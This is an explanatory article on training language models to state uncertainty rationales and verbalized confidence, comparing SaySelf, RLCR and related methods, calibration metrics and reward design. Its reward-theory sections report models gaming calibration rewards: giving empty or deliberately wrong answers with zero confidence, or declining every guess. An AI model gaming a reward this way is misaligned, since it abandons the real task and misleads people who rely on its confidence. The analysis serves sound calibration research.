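# Training language models to explain their uncertainty before stating a confidence

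## What an uncertainty rationale is and what it is meant to do

An uncertainty rationale is a short text in which a language model states what it is unsure about, and why, before it gives a confidence in its answer. The confidence is usually a number that the model writes out, such as "80%", which researchers call verbalized confidence. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers need another signal, such as this number, to know when to check an answer. Since 2024, some researchers have trained models to write a rationale before the number, hoping to make the number more accurate and to show readers which parts of the answer to check.

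Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, illustrate the difference with one question, "What is the main city of France?", and four replies:

- a bare answer: the capital of France is Paris;
- an answer with a percentage: the same sentence, plus "75%";
- an answer with a hedge: the model is "very sure" that the capital is Paris;
- an answer with a rationale: the model is 75% sure of Paris, the capital and commercial hub, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille.

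A percentage and a hedge both show how much doubt there is, but only a rationale lists the rival answers. Readers don't need that list for an easy question such as the capital of France, but for a question about a drug interaction or a court ruling, it would show them what to look up. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known work on training models this way, also suggests that a rationale could guide the model's next step, such as calling a search tool or asking a clarifying question.

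An uncertainty rationale describes what could be wrong with an answer, whereas chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models write before answering, supports the answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question that depends on which town the Howard Centre is in and when that town was founded. A chain of thought might place the Centre in Letchworth, recall that Letchworth was founded in 1903, and answer 1903. The rationale from their trained model examines the location, which this chain of thought assumes. It describes strong signs that the Centre is in Letchworth, mentions Welwyn Garden City (founded 1920) as a less likely location, and dismisses Cambridge. The two can overlap in practice, since a chain of thought may also include doubts. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) separates them by having its model write its thinking, answer,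 uncertainty analysis and confidence in separately marked parts of the reply.

For a language model, being unsure can mean giving different answers to the same question on different runs. This happens because the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and normally draws from them at random. The answers it would give over many runs, with their frequencies, form its answer distribution. Suppose a hundred runs of the France question produce Paris 75 times, Marseille 15 times and Toulouse 10 times. The sample consistency of "Paris" is then 75%, the share of samples that agree with it. Sample consistency can serve as a confidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every run.

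### Three measures, worked on ten answers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it marks 90%, nine in ten should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p. Here are ten hypothetical answers from a model that is not calibrated.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared difference |
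|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |

Expected calibration error (ECE), for which lower is better, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. At 0.9 the model is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7 it is right half the time, a gap of 0.20. At 0.4 it is also right half the time, so it is underconfident by 0.10. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16.

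The Brier score is the mean of the squares in the last column, which are calculated by counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The squares add up to 2.52, so the score is 0.252, and again lower is better. Three confident mistakes (answers 4, 7 and 8) account for most of the total.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, six correct and four incorrect answers can be paired in 24 ways. If the correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and the same confidence in 8, the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625. Random confidences would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

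None of these metrics is enough alone. A model that wrote 0.6 beside all ten answers would have an ECE of 0, because 60% of them are correct, and a Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the table's. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Stated confidence is often used for that decision. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that some systems route answers by their stated confidence, so a confidently wrong answer passes through the filter.

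SaySelf (Xu et al.) gives a formula for ECE that has no bins. It averages the gap between confidence and correctness over individual answers, which gives 0.42 for the table. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.48, and assigning every answer 1.0 would score 0.40, the best of the three. If the paper's code follows this formula, its ECE figures are not comparable with those in other papers, and a low figure can reflect extreme confidence values as well as good calibration.

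### Why the confidence has to be taught

Researchers usually shape a model's behaviour after its initial training in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Neither teaches the model to state its confidence accurately by default, and the usual versions of both seem to make its stated confidence less accurate.

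*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points, with confidence measured from the models' internal probabilities. When the models instead wrote a percentage for each of the four options in turn, average ECE rose from about 0.39 before tuning to about 0.61 after it, with the chat format in use. The ECE of 0.39 before tuning shows that even the untuned models were poor at putting their uncertainty into numbers.

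Human preferences may be part of the cause. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer confident-sounding replies whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same bias in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training.

Training for correctness brings a different problem. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As Damani and colleagues explain, a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance gets the same reward as an error. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE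 fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the Brier score was also 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC, since 37% of the answers were wrong. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift during training. On competition mathematics problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE of its verbalized confidence improved from 0.435 to 0.372, and accuracy increased by 11 points. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated confidence was almost unrelated to which answers were right.

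It is unclear how generally RL causes overconfidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that it follows from the objective. SFT rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its examples, which favours calibrated probabilities if the examples are representative. RL concentrates probability on whatever scores best, even when the advantage is small. (They measured internal probabilities, so the argument applies to written percentages only by analogy.) But experiments in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) are evidence against the strong version of this claim, that RL always causes overconfidence. On synthetic data with known true probabilities, the popular algorithm GRPO produced badly overconfident predictions, with an ECE of 0.24. GRPO scores each reply against a group of other replies to the same question and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Without that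 division, the ECE dropped below 0.01, and two other RL algorithms did equally well. Overconfidence is therefore a common result of RL as people now practise it, but probably not inevitable.

Newer models still have this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on one narrow task, five of six frontier models stated confidence that was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

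### From a number to a reason

The first attempt to teach verbalized confidence involved no reasons. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) divided 21 kinds of arithmetic task into sub-tasks by features such as the number of digits. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each sub-task and fine-tuned it to write that percentage after every answer to a question of that type. The labels are crude, as they admit. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low confidence because GPT-3 does badly on two-digit multiplication in general. The method still worked surprisingly well. After training on addition and subtraction, the model was tested on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, and had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for a fixed confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division it only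 matched the fixed confidence (0.155 against 0.153). Lin and colleagues remarked that RL with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct, would have been more principled, but they chose SFT because it was easier to run.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, labelled each question individually instead of by group. They ran the model once on each training question and compared its answer with the reference. Each training example then paired the reference answer with "I am sure" if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant without this comparison, they sampled ten answers per question, measured how much the answers varied, and attached "unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This variant already treats disagreement among a model's own answers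 as the sign of uncertainty, but it records that disagreement only as "sure" or "unsure".

SaySelf, which shares three authors with R-Tuning, keeps more detail about the model's uncertainty. Xu and colleagues objected that group accuracy treats unequal questions as equal and that sure/unsure is too coarse. Their model writes an answer, then a rationale, then a confidence from 1 to 10. A stronger model writes the training rationales by summarizing how the model's sampled answers disagree. The model is trained with SFT and then a round of RL.

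### Three claims and two kinds of faithfulness

Xu and colleagues claim that training with rationales improves calibration, that the rationales are faithful, meaning they capture the model's internal uncertainty, and that RL improves the result further. Each claim needs its own evidence. The RL reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, not on the rationale, so better confidence estimates after RL would not by themselves mean better rationales.

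"Faithful" also covers two properties. A rationale is faithful to the answer distribution when it names the alternatives the model produces, with roughly the right weights. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the ideal as a summary that leaves nothing important out and adds nothing. For a model whose answers vary among Paris, Marseille and Toulouse, a summary that mentions only Paris fails, and so does one that adds Orléans. A rationale is causally faithful when its content influences the confidence that follows it. Placing the rationale before the number makes this influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

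In the earlier example, the model answered Paris in 75 of a hundred runs, Marseille in 15 and Toulouse in 10. Suppose it writes that Paris is likely but Marseille and Toulouse are plausible alternatives, and then states 75% confidence. Both the rationale and the number are faithful to the answer distribution. An experimenter then replaces the rationale with "there is no serious alternative to Paris" and lets the model continue, and it writes 75% again. The original rationale therefore had no causal role, because the model would have produced the same number from the question and answer alone.

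The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model writes that it is torn between Paris and Lyon, then gives a confidence of 50%. If we replace Lyon with "no serious alternative", the confidence rises to 95%. The rationale affects the confidence, so it is causally faithful. But the model did not answer Lyon once in a hundred runs, so a reader who checked Lyon would be wasting their time.

Good calibration does not answer either question. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, without having the same beliefs. In discussing SaySelf's limits, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether chains of thought represent how a model reaches its answers, and concede that unfaithful chains could lead to unfaithful rationales. They reply that rationales substantially improve calibration, but even if true, this does not show that the rationales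 are faithful.

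## How training examples are made from disagreeing answers

SaySelf takes its training questions and reference answers from HotpotQA and generates the rest automatically. Mistral-7B, the model being trained, writes the answers. The number of similar answers determines the confidence, and GPT-4 writes the rationale. Xu and colleagues chose this method over human-written explanations because those may not match what a particular model is unsure about.

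### From a hundred replies to one label

Mistral-7B answers each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times, showing its reasoning each time, for a total of nine million replies. At a temperature of 1, a model draws each word from its own probabilities. Here the temperature is 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, this changes them to about 86% and 14%. The small change applies at every word of the reasoning, so the replies disagree more than they would at a lower temperature.

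A program called Instructor then turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The clustering procedure takes one reply, groups it with all the replies whose similarity to it is at least 0.9, and repeats this until all hundred are sorted. It keeps one randomly chosen reply per cluster. To justify the random choice, Xu and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.94 within clusters. They also read three clusters, a small sample for a dataset of this size, and found that 58%, 80% and 74% of the replies matched exactly and the rest differed mostly in wording.

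The clusters group whole replies, not just final answers. Clustering may therefore separate replies that reach the same answer by different reasoning, or combine nearly identical replies that end in different years. Either error would distort the count. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in a related method that teaches confidence without rationales. The method also samples 100 replies per question, but it compares only the final answers, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Comparing final answers is easier in that paper because its main tests use multiple-choice questions.

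The next step looks for a correct reply among those kept. A reply counts as correct if the reference answer appears somewhere in its text. Xu and colleagues say that this check is precise on factual questions, though it would also accept a reply that mentions the right name only to reject it. If no reply passes, the question leaves the dataset. Otherwise the correct reply becomes the answer that the model will learn to give, with this confidence:

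c = round(10 × S / N)

Here S is the size of the correct reply's cluster and N is 100. A cluster of 43 replies gives a confidence of 4. A cluster of fewer than five replies gives 0, which is outside the stated scale of 1 to 10, and the paper does not explain how it handles this case.

### The "Sky High" example

GPT-4 receives the question, the correct reply, the incorrect replies from the other clusters, and the share of samples in each cluster. Its prompt includes an example to imitate, which uses the question "Sky High starred the actress who is married to which actor?"

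| Sampled reply | Share of samples | Label shown to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Preston, married to John Travolta | 6% | correct |
| Kristen Bell, married to Dax Shepard | 33% | incorrect |
| Kelly Clarkson, married to Brandon Blackstock | 17% | incorrect |

The shares add up to 56%, and the example leaves out the other 44%. In the rationale GPT-4 should imitate, the speaker is uncertain about the actress, gives a "high probability" to Bell instead of Preston, admits to confusing Bell's voice roles with her on-screen appearances, and gives "some probability" to Clarkson. The formula turns 6% into a confidence of 1. The complete training reply would therefore name Preston and Travolta, give Bell as the likelier actress, and end with "My confidence is 1".

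This rationale summarizes the samples fairly well. It names all three actresses and puts Bell ahead of Clarkson. But it describes a third of the samples as a "high probability", and it expresses confidence only in words, although GPT-4 was prompted to include the confidence scores.

The explanation of the confusion has much weaker support. One sampled reply claims that Bell "voiced" a character in the film, and the rationale bases a theory about voice and screen roles on that word. Sampling can show that a model wavers between Preston and Bell but not why, so the cause given in the rationale is an outside writer's guess, written in the first person.

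The reply is also odd as a statement of belief, because someone who thought Bell was more likely than Preston would answer Bell. The answer and the rationale disagree because the pipeline selects the correct answer but chooses which doubts to include by how often they occur. This can happen whenever the correct cluster is smaller than an incorrect one.

The prompt also limits GPT-4 to one to three sentences and to facts that the model has shown in its replies. GPT-4 must not mention correctness or refer to "my responses", since the trained model will have only one response. If the incorrect replies turn out to agree with the correct one, GPT-4 should return "N/A" instead of a reason. Xu and colleagues don't say what they do with those questions. Removing them would skew the dataset towards low confidence, because questions without real disagreement are a natural source of high-confidence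 examples.

### Learning the three parts in order

For a question q, an answer with reasoning s, a rationale r and a confidence sentence c′, supervised fine-tuning maximizes the following sum over all the examples:

log P(s | q) + log P(r | s, q) + log P(c′ | s, r, q)

The first term covers the answer given the question, the second covers the rationale given the question and answer, and the third covers the confidence given all of these. They add up to the log probability of the whole reply, so the training is ordinary fine-tuning on three-part text.

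The model writes the rationale after the answer, so a doubt it raises in the rationale can't correct the answer.

The parts also differ in length. A rationale may have fifty words, while only one number varies in the confidence sentence. This training usually weights every word equally, so most of the signal after the answer concerns the wording of the rationale. This may be partly why fine-tuning alone gives weak confidence scores. Xu and colleagues add reinforcement learning because they observe that fine-tuning alone tends to produce similar confidence levels for right and wrong answers.

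### What a dataset of correct answers teaches

The fine-tuning examples contain only correct answers, apart from mistakes in the text check. The training set is therefore badly calibrated by the usual definition. Answers with a confidence of 1 should be right about one time in ten, but here they are right every time.

The labels make more sense as estimates of how often the original model gets the question right, which is about 6% of the time for "Sky High". If the trained model learned to estimate this rate and attached it to any answer it gave, it would state a confidence of 1 whether it answered Preston, Bell or Clarkson. It would be wrong most of the time, as a confidence of 1 implies. Its confidence would distinguish hard questions from easy ones, but not good answers from bad answers to the same question.

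Dropping the questions with no correct reply can make the trained model overconfident. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly half the time and never answers the other 40 correctly. The filter removes those 40, so the average label is 5, or 50% confidence, although the model's accuracy over all 100 questions is only 30%. If the trained model can't tell that questions like the 40 removed ones are harder, it will state about 50% on those too and be overconfident by an average of about 20 points across all 100.

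With 100 replies sampled per question, the filter mostly removes questions that the model almost never answers correctly. A question that the model gets right 6% of the time has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one correct reply in 100, compared with 46% in ten. At a success rate of 1%, the chance in 100 is still 63%. Unfortunately, the removed questions are also the clearest examples of when to state a very low confidence.

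A stricter filter can make the training fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state confidence based on agreement among its own samples. The first version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This left almost only high-confidence labels, and the training failed. A second version used all 2,000 questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training, AUROC then rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%.

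After the repair, the model stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points. The two values probably come from the labels, since either none or all ten of the samples had been correct on 84.6% of the questions. SaySelf is less likely to have this problem because it keeps questions like "Sky High" whose most common answer is wrong, and it draws more samples, which allows finer labels.

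Hager and colleagues deliberately include wrong answers in the training data. If a model gives the correct answer 900 times and a wrong one 100 times, they can add both to the dataset, the first with "very high confidence" and the second with "very low confidence". They also correct each answer's share of the samples before using it. On questions with known answers, they fit a curve from that share to the rate at which such answers are right. If answers with a 33% share were right only 20% of the time, an answer with that share would be labeled 20%.

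A model trained on wrong answers may learn to give them, so Hager and colleagues include a setting that limits how many enter the dataset. Their trained models still lost some accuracy. Compared with simply asking the model for its confidence, training lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.7% to 60.1% and raised its AUROC from 0.587 to 0.693. For Llama-3B, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.2% and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.743.

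Training the model to judge answers as a separate task may avoid this trade-off. Xie and colleagues train a model to assess a mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so it learns to judge the wrong ones rather than imitate them. In SaySelf, the model doesn't learn from wrong answers until the reinforcement learning stage, when it writes its own answers and the reward penalizes high confidence in wrong ones.

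### A writer with the answer key

GPT-4 has the other replies and a label showing which reply is correct, but the trained model will have neither when it writes a rationale.

The correctness label can still influence the rationale, even though GPT-4 is forbidden to mention correctness. The "Sky High" rationale describes confusion only about Bell, the wrong answer. A writer without the label could just as well have suggested that the model was confusing Preston with someone else. If GPT-4 regularly finds faults in the wrong answers and none in the correct one, the trained model may learn to find faults only in the alternatives to its own answer. When its answer is wrong, it would then explain away the right one. SaySelf does not test for this. A simple test would be to remove the labels from the prompt, have GPT-4 write the rationales again, and compare the two sets.

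In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) make training examples without the answer key. They sample many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B for the same request. An outside model then merges them into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence based on how many samples contain it. If 90% of the samples name Alt-J as the band and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph mentions both with roughly those confidences. They then train Llama 2 to write the merged paragraph directly.

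For "Sky High", this method would put Bell first at 33% and Preston further down at 6%. The doubts would fit the leading answer, but that answer would be false. Xu and colleagues' method gives a true answer, but the rationale may count against it. When the model's top answer is wrong, neither method can produce both a true answer and a rationale that fits it, because the truth has to come from outside the samples.

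The missing replies are a harder problem. A trained SaySelf model writes one answer and then describes its doubts, without drawing the other 99 samples. Much of the method's appeal is that generating one reply takes far less computation than generating a hundred. This is possible in principle because, when the model is about to name the actress, it already assigns probability to Preston, Bell and others, though it writes only one name. The results of Hager and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state, in one pass, a confidence derived from many samples.

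To state a low confidence, the model only has to detect that a question is hard for it, but to write a faithful rationale, it has to name the specific competing answers it would have produced. If it can't, the training still favours text that resembles GPT-4's rationales, with a named actress, a hedge and a plausible mix-up, and plausible competing answers are easy to invent for a question about a film.

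The model's uncertainty can also change during training. The samples come from the model before fine-tuning, which teaches it to answer Preston, so it may no longer favour Bell afterwards. Using the model's own replies as target answers probably limits the disruption. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with a set of maths problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but training on solutions it had generated itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. SaySelf uses the model's own answers, but GPT-4 writes the rationales.

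### Other writers and what they see

Two more methods separate the writing of doubts from the disagreement among the model's own answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model to hedge short answers, and *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) teaches it to mark uncertain facts in long ones.

| Method | Who writes the doubts | What the writer sees | What decides where doubt goes |
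|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 | question, sampled replies with their shares, which one is correct | disagreement among 100 samples |
| Band and colleagues | an outside model | sampled paragraphs | how many samples contain each claim |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-5 and three other models | question and true answer | spread of ten samples, measured separately |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o | claims from one reply, marked certain or uncertain | a fact-check of each claim |

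Tao and colleagues start with 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Qwen3-8B answers each one ten times. The researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate how widely they spread, a measure called semantic uncertainty. A fixed rule converts the result into one of five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write ten sentences per level for every question. For a question about Ken Noda's age when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House, the sentences at the high level give his age as 20, those at lower levels say he "might have been 20", and those at the last level are refusals to answer. The training set includes only the 40 sentences at each question's measured level, which makes 8,000 training pairs.

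The writers never see Qwen's ten answers, so their sentences hedge without mentioning competing answers or explaining the uncertainty. Writing the sentences separately can also produce bad training examples. If Qwen gives the same wrong age ten times, the spread is low, so the matching training sentence states the right age with full confidence. The model then learns to sound certain on a question it gets wrong. This is a real risk on SimpleQA, where even GPT-5-mini is right only about 20% of the time.

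Tao and colleagues used a small separate model to convert hedges into numbers. On NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, training raised AUROC from 0.501 to 0.733 and lowered ECE from 0.440 to 0.284. Training helped less on SimpleQA questions outside the training set, where AUROC rose from 0.479 to 0.577 and ECE fell from 0.778 to 0.755. Telling the untrained model to hedge when unsure worked better on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.663 and an ECE of 0.715.

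A single confidence for a long answer, such as a biography, would be of little use, so Yang and colleagues work claim by claim. GPT-4o splits a reply into individual facts, checks each against passages from Wikipedia or a web search, rewrites some of the false ones as doubts, and joins everything into a new text. For example, a false date of birth becomes "I am not sure when [a person] was born." The doubt is based on an error in one reply, not on disagreement among many, so a mistake the model makes every time gets the same wording as one it makes once. The rewriting also deletes the date, so the reader sees no alternatives.

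Yang and colleagues cap the doubts at 20% of the claims in the new text to keep it readable. An average biography by Mistral-7B contains 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. Under the cap, only about four of the false claims can become doubts, and the other 23 or so are left out of the training text. The model therefore gets more practice at omitting claims than at expressing doubt. After the full training, true claims fell to 12.3 per biography and false ones to 6.5. The average biography also contained 6.3 doubts and was more than a third shorter.

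A second training stage shows the model examples of misplaced doubts. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. The best version of each reply replaces false claims with doubts, the original ranks second, and the worst replaces true claims with doubts. Yang and colleagues then asked the model directly about each fact it had doubted, and counted a doubt as justified only if it was specific and the model got the fact wrong. The second stage raised Mistral's share of justified doubts from 77.1% to 80.7% on biographies and from 43.5% to 54.6% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Almost half of the doubts on LongFact were still unjustified or too vague.

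One experiment by Yang and colleagues bears directly on SaySelf, which uses an expensive pipeline to match each rationale to the model's own samples. They trained Llama 3 8B on data built from Mistral's replies instead of its own. With fine-tuning alone, the share of justified doubts stayed level on biographies, fell slightly on LongFact and rose on a third dataset. With DPO added as a second stage, it fell on all three, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the pattern of expressing doubt, while DPO requires examples of the model's own errors.

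These small losses suggest that much of what the models learned may be which kinds of fact any model is likely to get wrong. Dates, for example, accounted for 39% of Llama's doubts in biographies. SaySelf's rationales are more specific than these doubts, so the result may not carry over to them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model fine-tuned on its own disagreements has learned to report them.

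The model can also write its own training text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) prompts Qwen3-14B to reason step by step about both its answer and its confidence, then give a score from 1 to 100. Qwen does this 20 times per question to produce training data, and the same prompt is used for testing. The model therefore writes the training text from the same information it will have at test time, with no answer key that could leak into the text and no hidden samples to summarize. But a rival answer appears in the text only if the model generates it during that run. The sampling temperature is also higher for the training data (1.5) than for testing (0.6), so the model's answers are likely to disagree more in the training examples than in use.

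## Theory of what a confidence reward asks for

SaySelf's second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answer, rationale and confidence, and a formula turns the reply into a reward. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns the highest reward on average, which may not be what the formula was meant to encourage.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct, given everything the model can tell about the question, and the model states a confidence c. If a right answer pays f(c) and a wrong one pays g(c), the average reward is:

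p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

A good reward must meet two conditions. For any given answer, the expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. When the model states c = p, the expected reward must also be higher for answers with a higher p.

### SaySelf's reward

Xu and colleagues use this formula, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

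R = 1 − 2(correct − c)²

At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer pays 0.92 and a wrong one pays −0.28. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

1 − 2(c − p)² − 2p(1 − p)

The model's choice of c affects only the middle term, which is zero when c = p and reduces the reward otherwise. The formula therefore passes the first test, which makes it a proper scoring rule. It is the Brier score with its sign reversed and its scale changed.

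Squaring works because raising the confidence c slightly gains an amount proportional to 1 − c if the answer is right and loses an amount proportional to c if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected gain and loss balance when p(1 − c) = (1 − p)c, which happens only at c = p. Every smooth proper scoring rule has this same ratio of gain to loss.

SaySelf's reward fails the second test. When c = p, the expected reward is 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is 0.82 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right and 0.5 for one that is 50% likely. But an answer that is certainly wrong gets a reward of 1 if the model gives it zero confidence, so a model does better by writing nonsense with zero confidence than by making a real attempt that is right 90% of the time. SaySelf's scale starts at 1 out of 10, which may prevent a confidence of exactly zero. But if 1 means 0.1, nonsense given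 the lowest confidence still gets 0.98, and a real attempt needs a p of about 0.99 to match it.

Few models would jump straight to nonsense answers, but the formula also discourages small improvements on hard questions. When p is below 0.5, raising it towards 0.5 lowers the average reward. For example, going from 30% to 50% likely to be right lowers it from 0.58 to 0.50, because the model becomes less certain whether it is right.

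Two groups have trained models on this kind of reward without separately rewarding correctness. When Damani and colleagues applied a plain Brier reward to whole replies, accuracy fell to zero and the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, and its accuracy was below 0.1% on four datasets.

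SaySelf's accuracy didn't collapse, probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces, and a model fine-tuned on correct answers rarely produces nonsense. SaySelf's training was also short, taking about an hour for both stages together. The flaw in the formula may therefore do little harm in a brief run, but it becomes more dangerous with longer and more intensive training.

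### Paying for correct answers as well

Damani and colleagues repair the flaw in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which pays 1 for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier penalty:

R = correct − (correct − c)²

The average reward is p² − (c − p)². It is again highest at c = p, where it equals p², which is 0.81 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, 0.25 at 50%, and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Theorem 1 of the paper states the two results in general form. For any answer, the model maximizes its average reward by stating the true chance that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidences, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

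A stated confidence can be treated as a set of accepted bets on the answer. For every threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a tiny bet that wins 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. Stating a confidence of c means accepting all the bets with thresholds below c, and their payoffs add up to exactly the RLCR reward. Each bet is worth taking only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t, so the best policy is to state a confidence of p. A more reliable answer makes every accepted bet more valuable, and refusing them all gives zero reward, so the reward creates no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

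SaySelf's reward is twice RLCR's, plus 1 if the answer is wrong and minus 1 if it is correct. These fixed terms favor wrong answers by 2 points. Adding 2 to the reward for every correct answer would remove this problem and make the formula a rescaled version of RLCR's.

Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward that passes both tests consists of bets with some choice of stakes, plus fixed amounts that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. For a reward that is already a proper scoring rule, it is therefore enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence. In RLCR both earn 0 there, so the correctness bonus is only just large enough. Doubling the Brier penalty without raising the bonus breaks the guarantee, and a nonsense answer given with zero confidence then earns more on average than any honest answer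 with p below 0.5.

RLCR has its own weakness on hard questions, where it rewards improvement only slightly. Because p² is nearly flat close to zero, raising an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.17 for raising it from 80% to 90%. A plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases. Under the theorem, better answers earn more, but the difference may be too small to learn from.

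### Logarithmic penalties

Another well-known proper scoring rule sets the reward to the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is ln(c) if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 4.6, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

With the same bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the best confidence is still c = p, and the average reward there is:

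p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model does better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt beats this strategy only when p is above about 0.65. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero. Limiting the confidence to a range such as 0.005 to 0.995 and scaling down the penalty to match solves the problem.

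The table compares the average rewards when the model states the best confidence for each p.

| Reward | Best confidence | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | any | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SaySelf | p | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| RLCR | p | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Logarithm plus correctness bonus | p | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Linear (plus c or minus c) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

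Models sometimes exploit these gaps. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options, in which the model could decline to guess by answering −1 with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic reward, the model declined nearly every time and its accuracy was 0, whereas with RLCR it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

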